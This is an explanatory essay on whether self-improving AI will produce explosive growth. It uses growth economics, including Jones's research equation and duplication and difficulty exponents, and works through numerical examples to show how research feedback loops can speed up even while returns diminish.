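# Diminishing returns and explosive growth in the debate over self-improving AI

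## The dispute over self-improving AI and the ideas needed to follow it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems do much of the research that improves AI and years of advances arrive within months or less. AI already does some of this work, and the dispute is about where this will lead. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026 by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase in May.

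Sceptics argue that each further unit of research effort yields less, so self-improving AI must slow down rather than cause explosive growth. Proponents argue that AI which improves AI creates a feedback loop, so growth must become explosive. Both effects are real, but neither side compares their strengths. Progress slows despite the feedback loop if discoveries become harder faster than better AI adds research capacity. If that capacity grows fast enough, progress speeds up even though each unit of effort achieves less than the one before.

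The proponents' half of the mistake is perhaps easier to make, because a loop drawn on paper looks as if it should keep speeding up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might end civilisation, warns that a feedback loop does not by itself determine how growth changes over time. The links in the loop can also fail. A model that scores better on general tasks may be no better at the particular activity that is slowing research, and more research may not produce a better model.

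### Good's argument

The British mathematician I. J. Good stated the classic form of the proponents' argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

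The step from superhuman ability to superhuman design is sound, since Good built it into the definition of the machine. To get from there to an "explosion", he tacitly assumes that the process repeats, with the first machine creating a second, the second a third, and so on, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. But even if Good's premises hold and the process does repeat, an explosion need not follow. Suppose that the second machine is 10 points better than the first on some scale of ability, the third is 5 points better than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better successor, for ever, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. There would also be no explosion if the gains stayed the same size but each took twice as long as the last.

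In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, on the same grounds. The nine economists argue that the explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs short of an input such as human judgement or computing power.

Good's machine was superhuman at everything from the start, but the mechanism people now debate can start with less capable AI. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI. The effective workforce can grow without new computers, because more efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers or run them faster. An explosion set off by better software alone, with computing hardware and human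 staff unchanged, would be a software intelligence explosion, which is the subject of much of the recent literature.

### The uses of "recursive self-improvement"

The process is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), a term the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised in the 2000s. The term now has a wide range of meanings, which two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems, surveyed in a short research note. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, among others, use it for any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvements. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make the percentage rate of growth keep rising. Favaro and Clark mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and they add that no such system exists yet.

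Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that Clark used RSI in two senses in a June 2026 newsletter. "Maximalist" RSI is an AI system autonomously building its successor, while "prosaic" RSI is a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 technical papers and found that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" also cover quite different ambitions, from a system that revises its own answers to one that carries out AI research.

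The choice of definition matters because it decides many arguments in advance. For example, Lambert's essay *Lossy self-improvement*, in the newsletter Interconnects, takes RSI to require a closed loop that amplifies itself without losing efficiency, and then argues that friction will break these assumptions. Yet Lambert fully accepts that AI models are now central to the development of AI models. On a looser definition, Lambert would count as someone who thinks that RSI has arrived but will not cause an explosion.

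The more useful definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the loose one, in which AI systems contribute to any degree to the research that produces better AI systems. Ord's similarly broad definition includes cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also treats some version of the loop as already operating. By this definition, RSI is already happening, but that is very weak evidence for an explosion, because many technologies contribute to their own improvement. Engineers design computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips, and through decades of that feedback the capacity of chips doubled about every two years. That growth was fast, but its percentage rate did not increase.

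### Marginal returns

The sceptics' inference rests on the economic idea of diminishing marginal returns. The marginal return to an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, and marginal returns diminish when each additional unit adds less than the one before. For example, if one worker on a field harvests 10 sacks of grain, a second might add 8, a third 6 and a fourth 4, because they all share the same land. The total harvest still rises, from 10 sacks to 18, 24 and 28.

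How the harvest changes from year to year is a separate matter, since it also depends on how quickly the farmer takes on workers. With one worker in the first year, two in the second and four in the third, the harvest grows by 8 sacks and then by 10. The yearly gain has gone up while the contribution of each new worker has gone down. (In percentage terms this harvest is slowing, from 80 per cent growth to 56, and that difference between amounts and percentages will matter a good deal.)

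In AI, the input is research effort, meaning the total research labour of humans and AI. This effort raises the technology level, which economists often equate with the efficiency of AI software. Software is more efficient when a developer needs less computation to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues offer one simple measure, the time it takes to train a language model to the standard of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, better algorithms had cut that time by a factor of about 700, which means efficiency doubled about nine and a half times in seven years, or once every nine months on average.

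### Kinds of growth

Whether such a record counts as "accelerating" depends on whether growth is measured in absolute or relative terms. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, distinguishes absolute growth, under which a rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 3, from relative growth, under which a rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 4. A quantity that doubles every year is accelerating in absolute terms but growing at a constant relative rate. The dispute over the intelligence explosion is mostly about relative growth, which is simplest to track by how long each successive doubling takes.

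In the table every quantity needs two years for its first doubling. Only what happens afterwards differs.

| Kind of growth | First four doublings take | Ten doublings (1,024 times the start) take | Infinite at a definite date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2, 4, 8 and 16 years | 2,046 years | No |
| Exponential | 2, 2, 2 and 2 years | 20 years | No |
| Super-exponential, without a singularity | 24, 12, 8 and 6 months | about 5.9 years | No |
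| Super-exponential, with a finite-time singularity | 24, 12, 6 and 3 months | just under 4 years | Yes, after 4 years |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so every doubling takes the same time. That percentage can be small, so it is a mistake to use "exponential" as a synonym for "explosive", as people often do. Thorstad calculates that at 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

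Under super-exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The third and bottom rows show two forms of this growth that look similar at first but end very differently. In the third row, the second doubling takes one-half of the original 24 months, the third doubling one-third, and the fourth one-quarter. The total time grows slowly but without limit, so the quantity eventually passes every level but is still finite on any given date. In the bottom row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before it. The total of two years, plus one year, plus six months, and so on never exceeds four years, so infinitely many doublings occur within four years.

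This last case is a finite-time singularity. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described an example in 1985, which Ord retells. Suppose AI systems take over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed then doubles the speed at which they work, so the next doubling takes half as long.

No computer will become infinitely fast, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects an infinite result. A singularity is a property of an equation. It means that the equation must stop describing the world at some point before the date in question, when something the modeller left out becomes important. In a well-known precedent from 1960, a group led by the scientist Heinz von Foerster published a model of world population in which, as Thorstad recounts, continued growth of this kind led to an infinite number of people by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.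 Population did grow very fast for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the model was wrong about how long the pattern would last. A singularity in a model of AI progress is therefore no reason to expect infinite intelligence, but it does not refute the model either, since a great deal can happen before the equation fails.

Some of the vocabulary blurs these distinctions. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is much stricter than the common meaning of years of progress happening in months. "Explosive growth" sometimes means a high growth rate and sometimes a rising one. According to Cunningham's survey of definitions, the researcher Tom Davidson used it in 2021 for growth of the world economy above 30 per cent a year, and he and three co-authors used it in 2026 for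 super-exponential growth. An economy growing at a steady 35 per cent a year would meet the 2021 definition but not the 2026 one, because its growth rate isn't rising.

### Feedback and reinvestment

In a feedback loop, a system's output becomes one of its later inputs. The most familiar case is reinvestment. If a saver deposits $1,000 at a constant 10 per cent annual interest and leaves all the interest in the account, each year's interest also earns interest. The balance then grows exponentially, doubling about every 7.3 years.

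Suppose the bank now cuts the rate by half a percentage point each year, to 9.5 per cent, then 9, then 8.5. Each dollar in the account earns less each year, but the interest payments still rise, from $100 to $104.50, then about $108 and $112, because the balance grows faster than the rate falls. If the bank instead halves the rate every year, to 5 per cent, then 2.5, the payments shrink quickly and the balance never exceeds about $1,214. In both cases the saver reinvests all the interest and the return on each dollar falls, so these two facts are not enough to predict how the account will grow.

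Neither account accelerates in the relative sense, though, because the interest rate is the percentage rate of growth. Growth would be super-exponential only if the bank paid a higher rate as the balance rose. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the same three outcomes for AI when nothing outside the loop is growing. The percentage rate of progress may fall as the technology improves, so that growth fizzles out. It may stay constant, which requires an exact balance of forces. Or it may rise, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

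Unlike a bank's interest rate, which is set from outside, the rate of progress in AI research depends on how far the technology has already advanced, and this difference is central to the dispute. As the technology improves, the remaining problems get harder, so each unit of research effort achieves less, but more capable and cheaper AI also supplies more units of effort. If the amount of effort triples while the percentage gain from each unit halves, progress becomes one and a half times as fast.

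## Four things that "diminishing returns" can mean

Research effort can become less productive for several reasons, and writers on AI call most of them "diminishing returns". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, for example, uses the phrase both for researchers who duplicate each other's work and for ideas that get harder to find. Other writers mean that each generation of AI improves on the last by less, or that extra intelligence achieves ever less in practice. Any of these four claims can be true while the others are false, so evidence for one may have little bearing on the rest.

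### Duplicated work

Suppose a laboratory doubles its research staff overnight and progress becomes less than twice as fast. Some people are repeating what others are doing or waiting for them, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. Ideas have not become harder to find, because the new staff start from the same knowledge as the old.

The duplication exponent, λ, measures the strength of this effect. Multiplying research effort by some factor multiplies the speed of progress by that factor raised to the power λ. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the speed and there is no duplication. If λ is 0.5, twice the effort gives only about 1.4 times the speed, and doubling the speed takes four times the effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives what it calls a conservative estimate that a hundred times the research effort in one year is worth about as much as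 speeding research up thirtyfold, which implies a λ of about 0.74.

The effect doesn't require exact duplication. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which researchers must learn the latest results before they can add to them. The faster the field moves, the more time they spend catching up, so the speed of progress grows only with the square root of the number of researchers (λ = 0.5).

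AI agents doing research get in each other's way too. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that worked in parallel on the same program, added the same feature to the same starting version and got the same score. They overlapped again on the next feature, even though one had posted a note claiming it. Zhang and colleagues instead built a system in which a separate agent hands out distinct experiments. That agent accounts for less than 0.6 per cent of the text the system processes, but average progress fell in every comparison where they removed its assignments.

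Sharing results also seems to help. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a coordinated team of AI agents cut a language model's prediction error from 0.998 to 0.9777, while agents working in isolation reached only 0.9833. The isolated agents also ran fewer experiments (50 against 71), so isolation may not explain the whole gap. Still, λ evidently depends in part on how a laboratory organises its work. A laboratory could also run its AI researchers faster instead of adding more, since the extra speed doesn't create duplicated work.

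### Harder ideas

Even a lone researcher will slow down if the easiest discoveries come first. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The first fish caught are those that live in shallow water and bite readily, so the remaining fish are deeper and harder to fool.

The claim is that a fixed amount of research effort produces a smaller percentage improvement as the technology level rises. The difficulty exponent, β, measures how quickly the improvement shrinks. Each doubling of the technology level divides the percentage rate of progress by 2 to the power β. If β is 1, the research effort that improves a technology by 20 per cent a year will improve it by only 10 per cent a year once it is twice as good.

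One of Thorstad's examples is the drug industry, where a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. AI research has also used up some easy discoveries. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* mentions two that a developer can make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

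Better coordination does not replenish the supply of easy ideas. Thorstad grants that AI researchers would be better than people at mastering a large body of existing knowledge, and the need to master it is one reason human research slows down. But Thorstad argues that the depletion of easy ideas is a feature of the problem, so it would slow an AI researcher too. That seems right, although it leaves open how fast the difficulty rises.

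Duplication and harder ideas are difficult to tell apart in historical data because the number of researchers and the technology level usually rise together. Comparing fields at the same stage of development can help separate them. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* cites work by Chu and Evans, who found slower progress per researcher in larger fields even when equally mature, a difference that harder ideas alone would not produce.

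### Smaller gains from each generation

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) uses the term differently, to mean that each generation of AI improves on its predecessor by less than the previous generation did. In his example, the improvements halve each time, so the system never more than doubles its intelligence.

This claim describes the results but not the effort behind them. The gains might shrink because ideas have become harder to find, but also because the developer cut the research budget or now releases a new generation every three months instead of every year. With releases four times as frequent, gains half as large would still mean faster progress.

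*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) concludes that shrinking gains from rising spending refute the core of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. It reports that AI scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, rose by 16.1 percentage points in 2021 but by only 3.6 in 2025. Over roughly the same period, annual spending on research and development grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But no model can score above 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink eventually, however fast AI was improving.

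### Weaker practical results

A person can also accept that AI will become far more intelligent but doubt that this will achieve much. On this view, each further unit of intelligence, or of the computing power behind it, adds less to some practical result. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found that ten times as much computing power improves a three-day weather forecast by a third of a degree. Each further third of a degree takes another tenfold increase, so if going from 1 computer to 10 gives the first improvement, the second requires 100 computers and the third 1,000. They found the same pattern in chess ratings, which some sceptics of an explosion rely on.

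Their figures for the oil company BP show both weaker practical results and growing difficulty. Each tenfold increase in computing power raised BP's drilling success rate by 43 percentage points. With computing power held constant, the rate fell by 14 points a year because the easier wells were running out. On these figures, BP had to slightly more than double its computing power every year to keep its success rate steady.

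Weak practical results would make an intelligence explosion less useful or less dangerous, but might not prevent it. If better AI hardly improves weather forecasts, AI research does not slow down, because it doesn't depend on them. Weak results cast doubt on the explosion itself only if they occur in a skill that AI research depends on, such as choosing which experiment to run.

### Ceilings

A ceiling is a level that no system can exceed. Walsh treats the "limits of intelligence" as a separate argument, and so avoids the easy mistake of inferring a ceiling from shrinking gains. If there is a ceiling, gains must eventually shrink as a system approaches it, but they can also shrink without one, as two simple series show.

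If successive generations gain 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, halving each time as in Walsh's example, the total never reaches 2. If they instead gain 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gains still shrink every time, but their total grows without limit, because they can be split into endlessly many groups that each add more than 1/2. The gains of 1/3 and 1/4 together come to more than 1/2. So do the next four, from 1/5 to 1/8, because none of them is smaller than 1/8. The same is true of the next eight, the next sixteen, and every later group that doubles in size.

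Growth without limit can still be extremely slow. The total passes 2 with the fourth generation, 3 with the eleventh, and 10 only with the 12,367th. If every generation took the same time to build, nobody would call this an explosion.

Even the halving gains in the first series do not prove that nothing better is possible, because another line of research might start a new series from a higher level. Similarly, Ord points out that progress might stop at different heights. The best possible neural network, for example, may fall far short of the best possible algorithm running on the same computers. Ord also notes that in the growth equations economists normally use, diminishing returns alone can slow a technology down but never halt it, so modelers have to add any ceiling separately. How near a real ceiling may be depends on computers and algorithms, and cannot be calculated from shrinking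 gains alone.

### The scale of measurement

Whether the gains shrink can depend on the units. Suppose an AI system has a speed of 100, and a test scores it at 10 times the base-2 logarithm of its speed, so each doubling of speed adds 10 points. If three successive improvements raise the score by 10, 9 and 8 points, they raise the speed by 100, then about 173, then about 277.

| Points gained | Speed afterwards | Increase in speed | Percentage increase in speed |
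|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 373 | 173 | 87 |
| 8 | 650 | 277 | 74 |

The same machine's gains shrink when measured by score but grow when measured by speed. Changing the scale does not always reverse the result, though. If the second improvement had been worth only 5 points, speed would have risen from 200 to 283, and the gains would have shrunk on both scales. If the original pattern continues with score gains of 7, 6, 5 and so on, the increases in speed keep growing up to the seventh improvement and then shrink too.

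AI research has a real case of this kind. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, relate a model's accuracy on a single step to the length of the tasks it can complete. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing H steps is p multiplied by itself H times. The length at which it succeeds half the time is therefore

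H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

A model that is 98 per cent accurate on each step can manage about 34 steps. At 99 per cent it can manage 69, at 99.5 per cent 138, and at 99.75 per cent 277. Each gain in accuracy is half the one before, but the number of steps the model can manage doubles each time.

The formula assumes a constant error rate, but Sinha and colleagues found that many models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. This did not happen with models that reasoned before answering. The general pattern held up better, since among models that could all do a single step almost perfectly, the larger ones completed many more steps before failing.

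A change of scale can even remove a ceiling. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, but task length has no upper limit. Ord gives a similar example, in which the average time between a system's failures goes to infinity when its reliability reaches 100 per cent, even though the system has merely stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

For an intelligence explosion, the relevant scale is the one that measures how much AI contributes to further research. If AI systems that run twice as fast do twice as much research, that scale is speed, and the test score is only an indicator of it. In the table, the research labour available for the next round would then grow by 100, 173 and 277 units. The percentage increases still fall, so whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly the remaining ideas get harder. But if people had to approve every experiment, so that extra speed added little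 to research, a scale that rises more slowly than speed, perhaps one like the score, would describe the feedback better. Choosing between the two requires evidence about how AI is used in research, which a graph of speed or score alone cannot provide.

### Measures of intelligence

The choice would be simpler if intelligence had an agreed unit, but Ord gives two reasons why it has none. First, people disagree about what intelligence is. Many AI researchers measure the share of tasks a system can do, while the researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new ones. Second, even researchers who agreed to count abilities would have to decide how much weight to give each.

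The other reason, which gets less attention, is that ranking AI systems by intelligence does not fix the distances between them. Even if everyone agreed on the ranking, we could not tell from it whether the step from the fifth system to the sixth was larger than the step from the sixth to the seventh. Progress might then show increasing returns on one natural-looking scale and diminishing returns on another, and Ord is unsure whether there is always a fact about which scale is right. Walsh conceded much the same in 2016, writing that exponential growth in intelligence "depends entirely on the scale used".

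For this reason many modellers leave intelligence aside and track computational efficiency, which determines how much research labour the same computers can supply once AI does research as well as people. Ord points out that such a model describes an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" instead of an intelligence explosion. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was the better option. But he suggests that even very efficient AI might do poorly in fields where answers can't be checked reliably.

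Counting research labour also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* disputes this with the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which the paper calls implausible. The students might complete many routine experiments without any of them having the idea that made the experiments worth running.

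The objection is strongest while AI systems lack some of the skills research requires, because making more copies of a system doesn't add skills it lacks. The objection is much weaker once AI matches the best human researchers at every part of the work, since the copies would then be more like a thousand Radfords. Until then, a model that includes only efficiency may overstate how much research AI can do, and Ord's lower bound does not apply.

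## How growth can accelerate while returns diminish

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses made-up numbers to show how a loop can speed up while returns diminish. It assumes that AI has taken over all AI research and that the stock of computers is fixed. At first the computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough progress to double the software's efficiency, after which the same computers run two AI researchers.

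Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. Now suppose each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, so that the second takes three papers and the third takes 4.5. Two researchers finish the second doubling in a month and a half, and four finish the third in just over a month. Each doubling takes more papers than the one before but only three-quarters as long, and the whole infinite series of doublings would take eight months.

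In both cases, ideas get harder to find and all the extra efficiency goes back into research. The boundary between the two cases is where each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the workforce has also doubled and so finishes every doubling in the same two months.

### Jones's research equation

Forethought's example leaves out duplicated work, since two researchers always write twice as many papers as one. An equation from the economics of growth covers both duplication and harder ideas. It goes back to the economist Charles Jones. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with twice as many researchers would grow at twice the percentage rate. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicted this prediction and proposed a modified model. Its research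 equation, in the notation now common in work on AI, is

dA/dt = δ · E^λ · A^(1−β).

Here A is the technology level, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and E is research effort. The constant δ sets the general productivity of research. As before, the duplication exponent λ is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way, and the difficulty exponent β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find.

The exponent 1−β is easier to understand after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed of progress into its percentage rate:

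(dA/dt) / A = δ · E^λ · A^(−β).

*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses this version. More effort (E) raises the rate of progress through the factor E^λ, and a higher technology level (A) lowers it through the factor A^(−β).

If effort is fixed, only A changes. Each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β, so each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the last, or 1.32 times as long if β is 0.4. The technology keeps improving, but more slowly than exponentially. A larger δ would not prevent this slowdown. If research were twice as productive throughout, every doubling would take half the time, but each would still take 1.32 times as long as the one before.

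### Steady growth from growing effort

To keep the percentage rate constant, effort has to grow. E^λ must rise exactly as fast as A^β, and this happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. Rearranged, that gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E.

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5, and research effort that grows by 4 per cent a year sustains technological growth of 6 per cent a year. Cumulative effort, meaning all the research ever done, eventually grows by 4 per cent a year too, so technology doubles one and a half times for each doubling of cumulative effort. Forethought defines r as this number of doublings.

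Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth. Progress comes from research inside the model, but its long-run pace depends on something outside it, usually the growth of the population that supplies the researchers. According to Ord, though, Jones's 1995 paper suggests that better technology itself made exponential population growth possible. On that view, technology has long helped to produce its own researchers, although slowly.

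### Technology that supplies its own researchers

AI could shorten this loop a great deal. If AI does all the research and the stock of computers is fixed, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Effort is then proportional to the technology level:

E = kA.

The constant k depends on how many computers there are and what share of them does research. A company that uses 5 per cent of its computers for research has a smaller k than one that uses 50 per cent, so it progresses more slowly. But if each company keeps its share constant, k does not affect whether progress speeds up. "Full reinvestment" here means only that effort grows in step with the technology.

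Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = δ · (kA)^λ · A^(1−β) = δk^λ · A^(1+λ−β),

and dividing by A again gives the percentage rate of progress:

(dA/dt) / A = δk^λ · A^(λ−β).

The sign of λ−β determines how the percentage growth rate changes as the technology improves. If λ is larger than β, the rate rises and growth is super-exponential. If the two are equal, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the rate falls. When β is positive, λ > β is equivalent to r > 1.

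The earlier numbers help explain why r governs the loop as well as steady growth. With r at 1.5, effort growing by 4 per cent a year sustains technological growth of 6 per cent. In the loop, effort grows as fast as technology, so it would then grow by 6 per cent, which sustains technological growth of 9 per cent, and then 13.5. If r is two-thirds, effort growing by 6 per cent sustains technological growth of only 4 per cent, which the loop then lowers to 2.7 and 1.8. In reality the rate rises or falls continuously rather than in steps, but it moves in the same direction.

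This connection is also why economists estimate r from historical data. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual inference. If the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it, r is above 1, and progress should accelerate once better algorithms supply those inputs.

The idea of closing the loop this way predates its use with Jones's equation. Ord traces it to Solomonoff's example of AI systems that speed up computers and to later work by the roboticist Hans Moravec. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a network of research sectors that raise one another's productivity. Its condition for explosive growth, that the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, has the same form as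 the one derived here.

### A worked example

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so both kinds of returns diminish. Doubling research effort makes progress only 1.52 times as fast because some work is duplicated. Doubling the technology level cuts the percentage rate of progress to 0.76 of what it was because new ideas are harder to find. Under full reinvestment, each doubling of the technology also doubles research effort. The rate is therefore multiplied by both 1.52 and 0.76, or about 1.15 overall, so the next doubling takes only 0.87 times as long.

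If β is higher, at 0.9, and everything else stays the same, doubling the technology level cuts the rate to 0.54 of what it was, and 1.52 times 0.54 is about 0.81. Each doubling therefore takes 1.23 times as long as the last, even though AI still does all the research and every gain in efficiency still goes back into it.

The table compares these two cases with what would happen if effort stayed fixed. The first doubling takes 12 months in every row.

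| Research effort | β | Each doubling, compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.4 | 1.32 times as long | 12, 15.8, 20.9, 27.6 | 47 years |
| Grows with the technology | 0.4 | 0.87 times as long | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | 5.8 years |
| Fixed | 0.9 | 1.87 times as long | 12, 22.4, 41.8, 78.0 | 590 years |
| Grows with the technology | 0.9 | 1.23 times as long | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4 | 30 years |

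Returns diminish in all four rows, but growth accelerates in one of them. Growth slows down in one of the two rows with a complete feedback loop. When effort grows with the technology, whether growth accelerates depends on whether λ or β is larger. A feedback loop can speed research up greatly without causing an explosion. When β is 0.9, the loop brings a thousandfold improvement within 30 years instead of 590.

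In the accelerating row, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so all of them together take a finite time, about 7.7 times as long as the first. The exact solution shows how growth is spread over that period. If A₀ is the starting level and T is the date of the singularity, here 7.7 years away, then

A = A₀ / (1 − t/T)^(1/(λ−β)).

With λ−β at 0.2, the outer exponent is 5. Halfway to the singularity, after 3.9 years, the technology has improved 32-fold and its doubling time has fallen from twelve months to six. After 90 per cent of the time, just under seven years, it has improved 100,000-fold. Most of the growth comes close to the end, where the equation is least believable. For the first few years, this explosive growth would be fairly hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth.

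The value of r determines whether successive doublings get faster or slower, and for a given r, a lower λ makes that change more gradual. If λ were 0.9 and β 0.6, r would still be 1.5, but each doubling would take 0.81 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together would take 5.3 times as long as the first. Forethought calculates that with r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before. That calculation ignores duplication, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1. With λ at 0.6 and the same r, each doubling would take only about 20 per cent longer.

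### What diminishes when growth accelerates

Growth can accelerate while each unit of research effort yields less, if the yield is measured as a percentage gain. In the accelerating row of the table, each doubling of the technology also doubles research effort, while the percentage gain from each unit of effort falls to 57 per cent of its previous value. Doubling the effort more than offsets that fall, so the overall growth rate still rises by about 15 per cent (calculated before rounding).

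The number of AI researchers added per paper can rise even as each doubling of the workforce takes more papers, because each doubling also adds more researchers. In Forethought's accelerating example, the first two papers add one researcher, or half a researcher per paper. The next three papers add two researchers, or two-thirds per paper, and the next 4.5 add four, or almost nine-tenths per paper. In the version that slows down, the number added per paper falls from half a researcher to a third, then to less than a quarter.

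If research effort is proportional to the technology level A, so that effort equals kA, then progress per unit of effort is (dA/dt)/(kA), which is the percentage growth rate divided by a constant. The percentage rate therefore rises exactly when each unit of effort adds more to the technology in absolute terms. A sceptic could rule out acceleration under these assumptions by showing that, in a fully automated loop, each unit of research effort adds less and less to total research capacity. It would not be enough to show that the percentage gain per researcher is falling, which is what economists usually mean when they say that ideas are getting harder to find.

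The same distinction explains why Jones and Ord use different vocabulary. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, writes the exponent on A as φ, which equals 1−β, and assumes no duplication. When φ is positive, past discoveries help researchers produce more new ideas, which Jones calls standing on shoulders. Jones uses the comparison with a fishing pond only when φ is negative, while Ord speaks of "fishing out" whenever β is positive. In the worked example β is 0.4 and φ is 0.6, so Jones would say that past discoveries help and Ord would say that ideas are being fished out. Both descriptions are correct, because Jones counts new ideas in absolute terms while β concerns percentages.

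If λ is at most 1, as the usual account of duplication implies, r can exceed 1 only when β is below 1. Growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. But if they get so hard that a fixed team makes smaller and smaller absolute improvements, growth can accelerate only if doubling the team more than doubles its output.

### Loops that return only part of the gain

Doubling the technology does not necessarily double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by splitting the loop into three links and multiplying their strengths. The first is r, the second is the percentage by which AI capabilities rise when software efficiency rises by 1 per cent, and the third is the percentage by which research effort rises when capabilities rise by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1.

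Under E = kA, the last two links multiply to exactly 1, so growth accelerates if r exceeds 1. Without that assumption, an r of 1.5 requires the two links to multiply to more than two-thirds, which means that a doubling of the technology has to raise research effort by more than 59 per cent. If it raised effort by only 50 per cent, progress would slow down. If r were 1.1, a doubling would have to raise effort by about 88 per cent. A weak link is therefore most damaging when r is only slightly above 1.

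Cunningham and colleagues also write the condition as a sum, which makes papers easier to compare. Technology affects its own progress directly, with strength 1−β, and indirectly through the AI labour it supplies, with strength λ if reinvestment is full. Growth accelerates if the two strengths add up to more than 1. In the worked example they are 0.6 and 0.6, totalling 1.2. With β at 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.6, totalling 0.7. Progress with fixed effort slowed down in both cases because the direct effect alone is below 1.

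### Two traps of notation

That sum, 1+λ−β, is the exponent on A in the equation for the full loop. Ord calls it r, but it is different from the r that equals λ/β, which measures returns to research effort. The two are easy to confuse because both are above 1 when growth accelerates and below 1 when it slows, and they can have similar values near 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.9, for example, Ord's r is 0.7 and the returns to research effort are 0.67. Further from 1, they differ more. An exponent of 2 makes each doubling take half as long as the last, but returns to research effort of 2, with no duplication, correspond to an exponent of 1.5, which makes each doubling take 0.71 times as long. An exponent of 0 still means steady linear growth, whereas returns to research effort of 0 would mean that extra effort achieved nothing.

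The other source of confusion is β. An author can write the loop without a separate term for research effort, as dA/dt = c · A^(1−β), where c is a constant. The speed of progress then depends only on the technology level, and any positive β prevents an explosion. This seems to contradict the worked example, in which growth explodes when β is 0.4.

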